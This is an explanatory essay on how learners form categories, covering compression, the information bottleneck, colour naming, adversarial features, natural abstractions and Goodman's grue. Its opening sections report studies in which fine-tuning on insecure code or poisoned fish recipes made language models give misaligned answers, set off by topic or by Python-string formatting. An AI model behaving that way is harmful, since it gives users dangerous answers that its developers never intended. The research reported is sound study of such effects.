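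Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three kinds of explanation. Fine-tuning may strengthen a misaligned character the model can already represent, the model may respond to the intention the examples imply, or the cause may lie in the training process. The efficiency and stability results belong to the last group, but they could also explain why an existing character is easy to strengthen.

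### When the data support a condition

In the medical experiment, the condition "only on medicine" did not improve any prediction, because every example was about medicine. When the data also contain good answers to other questions, a condition can shorten the total description, as the clause about penguins did. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with training data in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and the other recipes were safe.

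When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the standard general questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 per cent of the time when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. The examples fit the rule "poison the fish dishes", but the model seems to have learned something closer to "sometimes be harmful when the subject is fish or the sea", even when the user isn't asking for a recipe.

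The boundary can also follow the format of the requested answer. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the general questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25 per cent when an instruction asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the code examples.

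In the training data, code-like formatting separated the harmful examples from the helpful ones, so a condition based on format could improve many predictions, even though people would not normally group questions by whether the answer should be a Python string. The watermarks in the coloured digit experiment had a similar role. It is less clear why mixing in good examples suppressed the broad effect so much more easily here than in Soligo and colleagues' experiments with medical advice.

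### Pretraining as a description language

For a pretrained model, the relevant length of a rule is the length of the instructions or changes that would make the model follow it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on the task. The program can use the model's weights, which don't count towards its length. Nobody can compute this complexity in general, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. Such a program might contain a prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights.

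The researchers looked for short programs for mathematics, translation and following instructions, using models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. With models that had only been pretrained, the best performance could require megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training, in which developers teach a model how to respond to users, reduced the size needed by several orders of magnitude, so training changes which behaviours have short descriptions.

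Suppose a model has one feature for harmful behaviour and another for medical subjects. Naming either feature takes 10 bits, and stating a condition takes 20. The rule "be harmful" then takes 10 bits, and "be harmful if the subject is medicine" takes 40. If the model also had a single feature for bad medical advice that took 10 bits to name, the narrow rule would be as short as the general one, and the same 6,000 examples could lead to a different result.

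Human writing may make the general feature more useful to a language model. A character who deceives people about one thing will often deceive them about others, so a feature for general malice would help to predict a wider range of text than a feature for malice only about medicine. In line with this, Soligo and colleagues found that the general direction had more influence than the narrow one on the model's predictions for pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activations for a prompt before fine-tuning accounted for between 20 and 50 per cent of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterwards.

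The invariance theorem does little to limit the effects of pretraining, because the interpreter would have to include the model's weights. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits, far more than 6,000 short answers need. More examples of the same kind would not help either, because both rules fit every piece of bad medical advice, which leaves the model in the same position as the gemmologist before t.

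This kind of explanation can easily become circular, because whatever rule a network learns, one could say that the network's existing features must have made that rule simple to express. Soligo and colleagues avoided this by training the narrow solution separately and comparing it with the general one. A stronger test would use Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method to estimate the complexity of both rules before fine-tuning, then check whether the model learns the one with the shorter program.

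## Do the categories that compress best match human ones?

Human categories often compress well, but so do many categories that no human language uses. Which categories compress best depends on what a learner needs to predict. A network that predicts something people don't care about, or that can use patterns people can't see, may do better with categories that look arbitrary to us.

### The information bottleneck

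The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 1999, is a measure of compression that makes the choice of target explicit. Suppose a speaker sees an object X and describes it with a word W, and a listener uses the word to predict a target Y, such as whether the object is edible. The best way to assign words to objects minimises

I(X; W) − β I(W; Y).

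I(X; W) is the *mutual information* between the object and the word, which is the average number of bits of information the word gives about the object. I(W; Y) is the average number it gives about the target. The constant β sets their relative weight, so that one bit about the target counts as much as β bits of description. If β is 1 or less, the speaker can do no better than use the same word for everything. As β grows, finer categories become worthwhile.

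To see how much the target matters, suppose a dealer has equal numbers of four kinds of emerald: green and blue ones first examined before time t, and green and blue ones first examined later. The dealer can use only two words. One listener wants to know each stone's colour. Another wants to know whether a certain collector will buy the stone, and this collector buys only green stones first examined before t and blue stones first examined later.

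| Words | Bits about the stone | Bits about its colour | Bits about whether the collector buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "green" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "grue" and "bleen" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With β = 2, "green" and "blue" score 1 − 2 = −1 for the first listener and 1 − 0 = 1 for the second. Lower scores are better, so the first listener needs the ordinary words and the second needs Goodman's.

Similarly, a listener who wants to know a word's first letter loses information if the S category leaves out *short*. But a listener who wants to know the word's first sound is better off with a category that leaves out *short*, *ship*, *sugar* and every other word that starts with a "sh" sound.

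Unlike a two-part code, the information bottleneck doesn't count the length of a category's definition, and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues exploited this with their encoder. The bottleneck penalises an exception only if it loses information about the target.

### Colour words

Colour naming is the main test of whether human categories compress well, because researchers have comparable data from many languages. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, added American English and compared each language with the theoretical limit.

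In their model, a speaker names a colour and a listener tries to work out which one the speaker had in mind. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly vague, so the model represents it as a cloud of similar shades in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The best set of colour words reveals as much as possible about the shade for a given number of bits.

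All the languages came close to the limit. The researchers also tested the model on languages they had left out when estimating how often people need to communicate each colour. These languages deviated from the limit by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measured complexity by the number of common colour words. The model's best artificial systems also resembled the real ones, and changing β alone produced systems like those of very different languages.

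Later studies extended the result. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) applied the same approach to names for household containers and animals. *The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* examined Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire. Its colour words changed over four decades but stayed close to the limit, which would have been unlikely under random drift.

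These results are good evidence that human colour words are efficient, but they don't show that compression alone produces human categories. CIELAB already reflects how humans see colour, including the sense of similarity they inherited through evolution. A creature that judged the similarity of colours differently would have a different set of efficient colour words.

Even within CIELAB, many efficient colour naming systems are unlike human ones. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial systems with three to ten colour words each. For each word, they picked a random central shade and made the word more likely for shades near it. The artificial systems tended to be more efficient than the human ones. About 38 per cent of the artificial systems were clearly unlike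 that of any surveyed language, and even this group was more efficient than the human systems.

Passing a language on to new learners seems to bring it closer to human ones. Carlsson and colleagues trained small neural networks in generations. Each new speaker learned from 300 of the previous speaker's examples, practised communicating with a listener, and then produced examples for the next generation. The resulting colour-naming systems were about as efficient as the random ones but tended to be more like human languages. Neither learning across generations nor communication had this effect as clearly on its own. Learning across generations may help because a new learner doesn't see every colour, so it can easily miss an arbitrary exception.

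Networks that only need to understand each other can develop very odd categories. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) found in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* that networks playing a colour game balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. But Carlsson and colleagues point out that some of the networks' categories differed from human ones.

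In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) started with networks that had learned English colour words from people. They then rewarded a speaker and listener for picking out the right colour from three. The networks communicated well, but categories such as "green" became highly non-convex, with gaps that human colour categories usually lack. The researchers suspected that each pair was developing private conventions. When one speaker communicated with up to 30 listeners, its categories became more convex.

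### Colour words in language models

Language models don't all use colour words as people do, even though they have learned from human descriptions of colour. In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) asked 39 models to name the 330 survey colours in English. They presented the colours as numerical coordinates, and also as images to models that could process them. Many models made fewer distinctions than English speakers, and some of their systems looked more like those of other languages in the survey. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came closest to English.

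To find out whether models prefer efficient categories or merely repeat English ones, Imel and Zaslavsky invented words and assigned them to colours at random. They showed a model some examples and asked it to label all 330 colours. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round. The prompts gave only numbers and didn't mention colour.

Over successive rounds, the systems became more efficient and more like human languages in all four models. Three of the models ended up with fairly simple systems, while Gemini 2.0 covered the full range of complexity found in human languages. Nobody had trained these models on the information bottleneck, so the result suggests that a preference for efficient categories can arise without such training.

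However, the models may have recognised the numbers as colours, because the coordinates were in sRGB, a standard format on computers. In the English test, even the best models did poorly with CIELAB coordinates, although these match human vision better. This suggests that the models' human-like categories depended partly on prior exposure to sRGB.

### Short rules and stored exceptions

The information bottleneck doesn't take into account the length of a category's definition, but human learners seem to be sensitive to it. In 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman reported that people find a concept harder to learn when its shortest logical formula is longer.

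The pattern appears in a 1961 experiment by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, which compared six ways of dividing eight objects into two equal groups. The objects might be black or white, triangular or square, and large or small. For each division, the table shows how many times the shortest formula using "and", "or" and "not" must mention a trait. The order of difficulty comes from Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*.

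| Type | Example of the concept | Mentions of a trait | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Black objects | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Black triangles and white squares | 4 | Second easiest |
| III | Large black objects and small triangles | 4 | Harder |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the traits black, triangular and large | 5 | Same as type III |
| V | Black objects except the small square, plus the small white square | 6 | Same as type III |
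| VI | Objects with one or all three of the traits black, triangular and large | 10 | Hardest |

Formula length predicts the overall order of difficulty but not every step. Types II and III need the same number of mentions, yet people learn type II more easily. Adding the phrase "exactly one of" to the language would explain this, because type II would then need only two mentions. But type VI would need only three, fewer than type III, and people find type VI the hardest. The results are therefore evidence about the language in which people seem to encode concepts, as well as their preference for short descriptions.

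Type V is a rule with exceptions, and people find it no harder than types III and IV. In 1994, the psychologists Robert Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley proposed RULEX ("rule plus exception"), a model of how people learn such categories. The learner first looks for a simple rule that works in most cases, then memorises some of the exceptions, often only in part. Different people may settle on different rules.

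Data from Nosofsky and colleagues fit this account. People learned to sort nine objects with four traits into two groups. Sorting by the first trait alone gets seven of the nine right, and so does sorting by the third, but the two rules have different exceptions. According to the figures that Marinescu and colleagues reproduce, people later sorted the five objects that fit both rules correctly 77 to 85 per cent of the time, and the four that are exceptions to one rule 59 to 64 per cent of the time. If half the people had used each rule and nobody had memorised exceptions, they would have sorted those four correctly about 50 per cent of the time.

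These averages don't prove that people store exceptions separately. The Rational Rules model, which considers many formulas at once and gives more weight to short ones, accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the same data. Because it allows for mislabelled examples, it can favour a simple rule that gets a few cases wrong.

The simplicity bias that networks have before training, described in the last section, was not enough for an ordinary small network to learn these concepts as people do from so few examples. When Marinescu and colleagues briefly trained the network on the nine objects, it gave every object the same probability of belonging to the first group. After they trained it on 10,000 other concepts, drawn from a prior that favours short formulas, its answers accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

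So human concepts can include exceptions but, unlike the missing *short*, the exceptions in RULEX correct mistakes that the general rule would make.

### Do language models compress more than people?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, argue that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They used data from three classic 1970s studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. People in those studies judged how well items fit a category, such as whether a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers took each item's embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word inside a model, from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

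The researchers first compared category boundaries. They sorted each model's embeddings into compact clusters with an algorithm called k-means, then measured how well the clusters matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60.

The exact level of agreement is uncertain. The paper's main text gives an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings, which represent words before the model takes context into account, but its detailed table lists no score above 0.29 for them on any of the three datasets.

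Agreement about typicality was weaker. The researchers tested whether the embeddings of typical birds, such as "robin", were closer to the embedding of "bird" than those of less typical birds. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. Some older or smaller models did better. Word2Vec, an early method for making word embeddings, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.44.

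To compare compression, Shani and colleagues gave each set of categories a score:

I(X; C) + β × spread.

Here I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's category C gives about which item it is, and the spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. With β = 1, the models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories for every number of clusters. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep less efficient categories that support flexible reasoning.

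### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison favours the models because k-means searches for the clusters with the smallest spread, and spread is part of the score. The human categories were fixed in advance, and the researchers appear to have measured their spread in the models' embedding spaces.

Suppose a model places four words at 0, 1, 9 and 10 on a line. K-means pairs 0 with 1 and 9 with 10, for a spread of 0.25, while any other way of pairing them has a spread above 20. Human categories that paired the words differently would look inefficient here, even if they were perfectly compact in a space based on human similarity judgements. In that space, the model's clusters might well look inefficient instead.

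The other part of the score rewards categories of unequal size. One of the three studies has 552 items in ten categories, and I(X; C) would be 3.3 bits if those categories were equally large. Putting 543 items in one category and one item in each of the other nine would reduce it to 0.17 bits, but few people would call that a better set of concepts. The sizes of the human categories also depend on how many examples the psychologists chose to include, so they are weak evidence of how people store concepts.

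The score also leaves out the external target that the information bottleneck normally requires. Shani and colleagues had no such target for these concepts, so they used closeness in the embedding space instead. In the colour studies, by contrast, human and artificial systems share the task of helping a listener identify a colour, and the human systems come close to the limit. The two results are compatible because human categories can be efficient for communication but inefficient as clusters in a language model's embedding space.

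The typicality result doesn't depend on k-means, so these objections don't apply to it in the same way. But it relies on the distance between two embeddings, and a model does much more processing before it answers a question about robins. Shani and colleagues describe their measures as "one lens among many". They also found no significant relation between the compression score and general knowledge in 13 models.

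Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but other researchers have compared people and models by their answers. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), 20 people and five models rated 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. Larger models were closer to people overall, but not on every aspect. For example, whether a word refers to something living stood out more in the models' ratings, while spatial meaning stood out more in people's.

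*Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) supports part of Shani and colleagues' account. When people and three language models retrieved words one after another, people's sequences were more varied, with larger jumps in meaning between words. But this difference may reflect how a model chooses its next word more than how it divides words into categories.

### Patterns that people cannot see

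Image classifiers can use patterns that predict well but mean nothing to people. Researchers discovered this through adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. In one example, a change too small for people to notice made a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. At first, many researchers thought networks made such errors because they had fitted random noise in their training data.

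In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that this could not be the whole explanation. They altered images slightly so that a network would misclassify them, such as by mistaking a dog for a cat. They then labelled the altered images with the network's wrong answers and trained a new network on them. To a person, the pictures labelled "cat" still showed dogs. Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that really occur in pictures of cats.

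Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features* because they help predict the label but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. When the researchers removed these features from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images.

A compression objective rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not people can see it. A non-robust feature also still predicts the labels on new images from the same source, unlike the watermarks in the coloured digit experiment.

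### Buckner's deeper riddle

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that non-robust features pose a deeper riddle than grue. These features pass the usual test for projectibility, since patterns found in some images support correct predictions about others, but people don't find them natural. Quine's appeal to evolution doesn't rule out that categories people find unnatural can work too.

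Preferring green to grue loses no accuracy before t, but using only features that people recognise may already lose some, and researchers can measure how much. Buckner suggests that this loss could matter in fields such as protein folding, where the patterns that help a network predict a protein's shape may be too complex for people to understand.

A useful feature need not belong to the things in the picture. Buckner thinks the debate has relied too heavily on a choice between signal and noise, and adds a third possibility, the artefact. A lens flare in a photograph is an artefact whose shape comes partly from the camera, but a viewer can use it to work out where the sun is. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged pattern in his vision predicted where he was, although it was not a feature of the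 forest.

But a pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks plain and dark to a human may have striking markings that another bird can see. Non-robust features could be like the markings or like the lens flare, and they could support accurate predictions in either case.

Buckner suggests three ways to investigate:

1. Researchers could classify the features and find out which design choices produce them. They solved a similar problem with networks that generate images, where they traced checkerboard patterns to one step in the processing.
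2. They could look for the same feature with very different learning methods. A feature that appears every time is less likely to be an artefact of one method.
3. They could test whether acting on the feature changes anything else. Medicine might remove the migraine pattern, but it would leave the forest as it was. If changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folded, the pattern would probably be real.

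Buckner acknowledges that these tests have limits. What counts as an artefact depends partly on the purpose; a film director, for example, may want lens flares. Comparing several networks can also mislead if they have similar designs. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, but this could mean either that the networks have detected the same real pattern or that they share an artefact.

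### Evidence since Ilyas and colleagues

Non-robust features explain some adversarial examples, but others are plain errors. In a 2019 discussion of the original experiment, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later came close to carrying out Buckner's second test. Li, Wang and colleagues compared networks trained with labels to networks that learned in other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features were useful to the networks trained with labels but much less useful to the others. Robust features, which survive small changes to the image, were useful across more of the training methods. The researchers concluded that non-robust features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

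This supports the artefact explanation, at least for the features tested, but it is not conclusive because a learning method can miss a real pattern.

People may also notice more of these patterns than the early examples suggested. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw images that looked like nonsense and guessed how a network would label them. They did better than chance on most images. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues found that very small adversarial changes can also influence people's judgements. For example, people saw two altered pictures and chose which looked more like a cat. Even with unlimited time to look, they were slightly more likely than chance to pick the one altered to look like a cat to a network.

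## Would different learners arrive at the same categories?

Learners that make the same predictions about the same observations must share some of their variables, if variables of the right kind exist. Large neural networks trained on different kinds of data also partly match in which things they treat as alike. But learners can classify nearly every case the same way and still draw a category's boundary differently. The two learners in Goodman's riddle don't make the same predictions, so the first result doesn't apply to them.

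### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that many kinds of learner will arrive at roughly the same high-level categories, including most human ones. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set it out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He starts from the observation that distant parts of the world affect each other through very little information. A gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the angle to which the gear has turned. Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims:

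1. *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
2. *Human compatibility.* These summaries are the categories people use in everyday thought and language.
3. *Convergence.* A wide variety of learners use approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth considers the first two claims empirical. He proposes simulating a physical system in detail, calculating what information reaches its distant parts, and checking whether people recognise the result. He calls convergence a more mathematical claim that researchers should ideally support with theorems, though they may need experiments to find out which ones to prove.

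A later review, *Natural Abstractions* (2023), separates the claim that many learners use similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical description identifies those abstractions. Learners could converge on abstractions that the description fails to identify, and a theorem about the description could be correct even if few real learners use the variables it describes.

### Natural latents

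Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem of this kind. A latent variable is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose a learner observes two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and explains them with a latent variable Λ. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation.* Once the learner knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
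2. *Redundancy.* The learner can work out Λ from either part alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions in a container of gas at equilibrium. An experimenter can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas. Once they know the temperature, measuring the molecules' movements in one chunk gives them almost no further information about the movements in a distant one.

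For an exact example, suppose a dealer fills half his crates with green emeralds and the other half with blue ones. The stones' weights vary independently of one another and of colour. Alice takes two stones from one crate and records the colour and weight of the first as X₁ and of the second as X₂. The table compares four variables she might use. For the one about mines, suppose four mines fill the crates, two with green stones and two with blue, and their stones are otherwise alike.

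| Variable | Does it make the two stones independent? | Can Alice work it out from either stone? |
|---|---|---|
| The colour of the crate's stones | Yes | Yes |
| Which mine filled the crate | Yes | No |
| Whether the crate contains emeralds | No | Yes |
| The colour, except that a green crate counts as blue if the first stone weighs over 3 carats | No | No |

Only the colour is a natural latent. The gerrymandered version fails the redundancy condition because the second stone doesn't reveal the weight of the first. It also fails the mediation condition because a crate that counts as blue may contain stones of either colour, so the colour of one stone still gives information about the other.

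### Why the variables have to match

Another learner, Bob, might explain the same stones by the mine they came from. His variable is supposed to make the stones independent, so no mine can supply both green crates and blue ones. If one did, Bob could know the mine and still learn the second stone's colour from the first. Since each mine supplies only one colour, Bob can work out Alice's variable from his own.

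The same argument applies to any variable that makes the two parts independent. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a natural latent is a function of any such variable another learner uses. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each variable is a function of the other, so the two match one to one.

They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could choose the first stone itself as his latent variable, since someone who knows everything about the first stone can learn nothing more about the second from it. Alice's variable would then be a function of Bob's only if she could work it out from the first stone. Bob could also choose the second stone, so for the guarantee to hold, Alice must be able to work out her variable from either stone alone, which is the redundancy condition.

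The guarantee depends on how the learners divide up their observations. If X₁ contained the colours of both stones and X₂ contained their weights, the two parts would already be independent. Colour would no longer be a natural latent, because nobody could work it out from the weights. Wentworth and Lorell therefore assume that the learners agree on a division. They also point out that many systems have no natural latent.

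### Grue and the agreement on predictions

The theorem also assumes what Wentworth and Lorell call agreement on observables, meaning that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. This assumption doesn't hold in Goodman's riddle.

Suppose X₁ is the colour of an emerald examined before time t, and X₂ is the colour of one first examined after t. Alice is sure that emeralds are either all green or all blue, and Bob is sure that they are either all grue or all bleen. Before seeing any emeralds, each considers their two possibilities equally likely.

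| Emerald examined before t | Emerald examined after t | Alice's probability | Bob's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue | Blue | 1/2 | 0 |
| Green | Blue | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blue | Green | 0 | 1/2 |

Alice and Bob each have a perfect natural latent. Alice's is the colour that the emeralds share, which she can work out from either stone. Bob's is whether the emeralds are grue or bleen, which he can also work out from either stone, since a green one before t and a blue one after t are both grue. The two conditions test whether a variable fits a learner's own expectations. Alice's variable fits hers and Bob's fits his, so the conditions don't favour green over grue.

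If somebody examines both emeralds before t, Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and the theorem applies. Alice's "green" then corresponds exactly to Bob's "grue", so anyone who compared the two learners before t would find a perfect translation between their variables. That translation would fail for the first emerald examined after t.

The theorem does cover differences in vocabulary. Carol, for example, speaks Goodman's language but expects emeralds found after t to be green, so she predicts that a grue emerald before t will be followed by a bleen one after it. Both conditions concern only probabilities, so renaming the colours after t doesn't affect them, and Carol has the same natural latent as Alice. For the same reason, natural latents, unlike Gärdenfors's convex regions, don't depend on a choice of similarity space. But the theorem doesn't cover Alice and Bob, because they disagree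 about emeralds rather than words.

### How much room is left for exceptions?

The theorem also allows gerrymandered categories when learners agree about everything. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two printed copies of the same word, each with its own smudges. The natural latent is the word itself. A reader can tell from either copy whether the word starts with S and whether it belongs to "starts with S, except *short*". Knowing either category does not make the copies independent, because neither category specifies the whole word, so neither is a natural latent. Two learners who both represent the word can each compute either category from it, and the theorem does not determine which one they will use.

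Real systems rarely meet the two conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely at the start. She tosses it 1,000 times and notes whether more than half the tosses were heads, then does the same with another 1,000. The two results usually match, and knowing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the result of the other. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

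An allowance of this size could let many exceptions go unnoticed. Two yes-or-no variables can differ in about 1.6 per cent of cases before the uncertainty about one, given the other, exceeds 0.12 bits. If they differ in only one case in 10,000, as with the deadly mushroom in an earlier example, the uncertainty is at most 0.0015 bits.

In the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth also proposes that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, so that none lies arbitrarily close to another. This would rule out such near-copies. People who have never encountered snow may lack the concept, but two people who have it won't have slightly different versions. A comment on *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* adds that natural concepts would then be Schelling points for words, meaning options that people can settle on without prior agreement.

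If Wentworth is right, "starts with S" and "starts with S, except *short*" can't both be natural. His evidence is that people learn what somebody means by a word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among every conceivable category. This is good evidence that people consider relatively few categories, but weaker evidence that their categories match in every detail, because a few examples of snow would seldom reveal a disagreement about a rare kind of sleet. The approximate theorem doesn't establish that natural categories are discrete either, since a variable that differs from a natural latent in very few cases will also nearly meet both conditions.

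### Do natural categories depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that learners converge because they are similar, not because of anything in the world. A robot with a black-and-white camera won't develop the category "blue", even if it operates alongside a robot with a colour camera. Learners would need similar sensors, goals, surroundings, and limits on memory and computation to share categories.

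The essay's main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor and can change the colour of the pixel under it. One version of the game rewards black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. Another rewards black pixels in the central four-by-four square and white ones around the edge. A player who needs a short program will use the category "top half" in the first version and "central square" in the second. A player with plenty of memory needs neither category, because it can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels.

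We would expect this from the mathematics of natural latents. The game resets the pixels at random. If it sets each one independently, no part of the grid gives any information about the rest, so the grid's only natural latent is a constant. The players' categories come entirely from the scoring rules.

In his reply to the essay, Wentworth accepts that learners need largely the same environment but denies that they need similar sensors or goals. People can't see radio waves or infrared light, but they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. He says that if learners with different goals failed to converge, this would count heavily against the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward general-purpose abilities and the learners acquire them. The pixel game rewards only one narrow skill. Another commenter points out that if the two players shared a grid, each would need the other's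 category to predict the other's moves.

The reply deals with the pixel game, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If a learner has odd categories, a defender can always say that its abilities weren't general enough. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure a learner's generality before looking at its categories.

Unusual goals don't always lead to unusual categories. Someone who wants to know where one particular gas molecule will be in an hour can do little better than measure the temperature, pressure and volume, because collisions quickly magnify any error in the measured positions. This argument assumes instruments of limited precision, and an observer who could track every molecule perfectly would have other useful variables. Even in the standard physics of gases, physicists make some of the choices themselves. To calculate the entropy of a classical gas by counting its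 possible states, they first divide a continuous range of states into cells, and the laws of mechanics don't fix how large those cells should be.

People with the same senses and surroundings can also use different concepts for the same task. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by following the position of a third island relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, but it is sometimes imaginary. The navigators found it extremely hard to understand maps drawn from above. This counts against the idea that a task has only one natural set of concepts, but it is compatible with Wentworth's weaker position that not every mind uses every natural abstraction.

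*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes the more modest claim that learners may share categories when they face similar data and pressures, and may stop sharing them when their design or training changes. The claim is based on convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, although their ancestors looked very different. But both also inherited a backbone, whereas squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with bodies unlike either.

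On this account, agreement between today's AI models is weak evidence about learners in general, because the models learn from photographs and text that people produced, mostly about roughly person-sized things that change at a pace people can follow. One commenter objects that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use few resources, are nearly universal. That is a good reason to expect any capable learner to have categories such as "solid object", but less reason to expect the same exceptions, since the networks that learned watermarks or non-robust features were also under pressure to predict well.

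### Categories that serve something other than prediction

In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), the writer Zack Davis asks why anyone would choose a category with a "squiggly" boundary. He imagines a factory that sorts objects called bleggs and rubes. Bleggs are blue and egg-shaped and contain the metal vanadium, while rubes score low on blueness and egg-shape and contain no vanadium. A computer scores each object's blueness and egg-shape from 0 to 7 and sends a category label to other machines, which use it to predict the object's properties.

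Davis measures how useful a set of labels is by the average squared error of a machine's predictions. The error is 13.63 before the machine receives a label. The natural labels reduce it to 1.38, but labels with a squiggly boundary reduce it only to 4.12.

Two labels can carry the same number of bits but differ in how much they help a learner. Suppose a machine has to guess a whole number chosen at random from 1 to 8. Learning whether the number is odd or even gives it one bit of information, and so does learning whether the number is above 4. But the first fact lowers the average squared error only from 5.25 to 5, while the second lowers it to 1.25. Compact categories are better when small errors are less bad than large ones.

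Now suppose that the programmer secretly owns a share in the factory's supplier, which earns $2 for every object labelled a blegg and $1 for every object labelled a rube. The programmer wants to minimise the squared error minus the supplier's revenue in cents. The squiggly boundary is now better, scoring −151.57 against −142.62 for the natural one, because it adds 2.74 to the error but brings in almost 12 cents more per object.

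For Davis, a squiggly category is a sign that somebody is optimising for something besides accurate prediction. This fits the sparse autoencoder that left *short* out of its S category, since the exception reduced the activity penalty without improving the reconstruction. The word "deception" in Davis's title fits the programmer better than the autoencoder, which has no intent to mislead.

A squiggly boundary can also be the best one for prediction, as "grue" was for predicting what the emerald collector would buy. Davis gives the example of poison. Cyanide and hemlock have little in common for a chemist who has never heard of human beings. The category of substances that poison people would have a squiggly boundary on a chart of chemical properties, but it is compact on a chart of effects on human health. Davis accepts that a learner's values can determine which chart it uses, but argues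 that once the chart is fixed, the data determine which categories work best. We therefore can't tell from an odd boundary alone whether a learner is optimising for something other than prediction or predicting something that people don't care about.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers have tried to measure convergence by comparing trained networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are the shadows of the real world.

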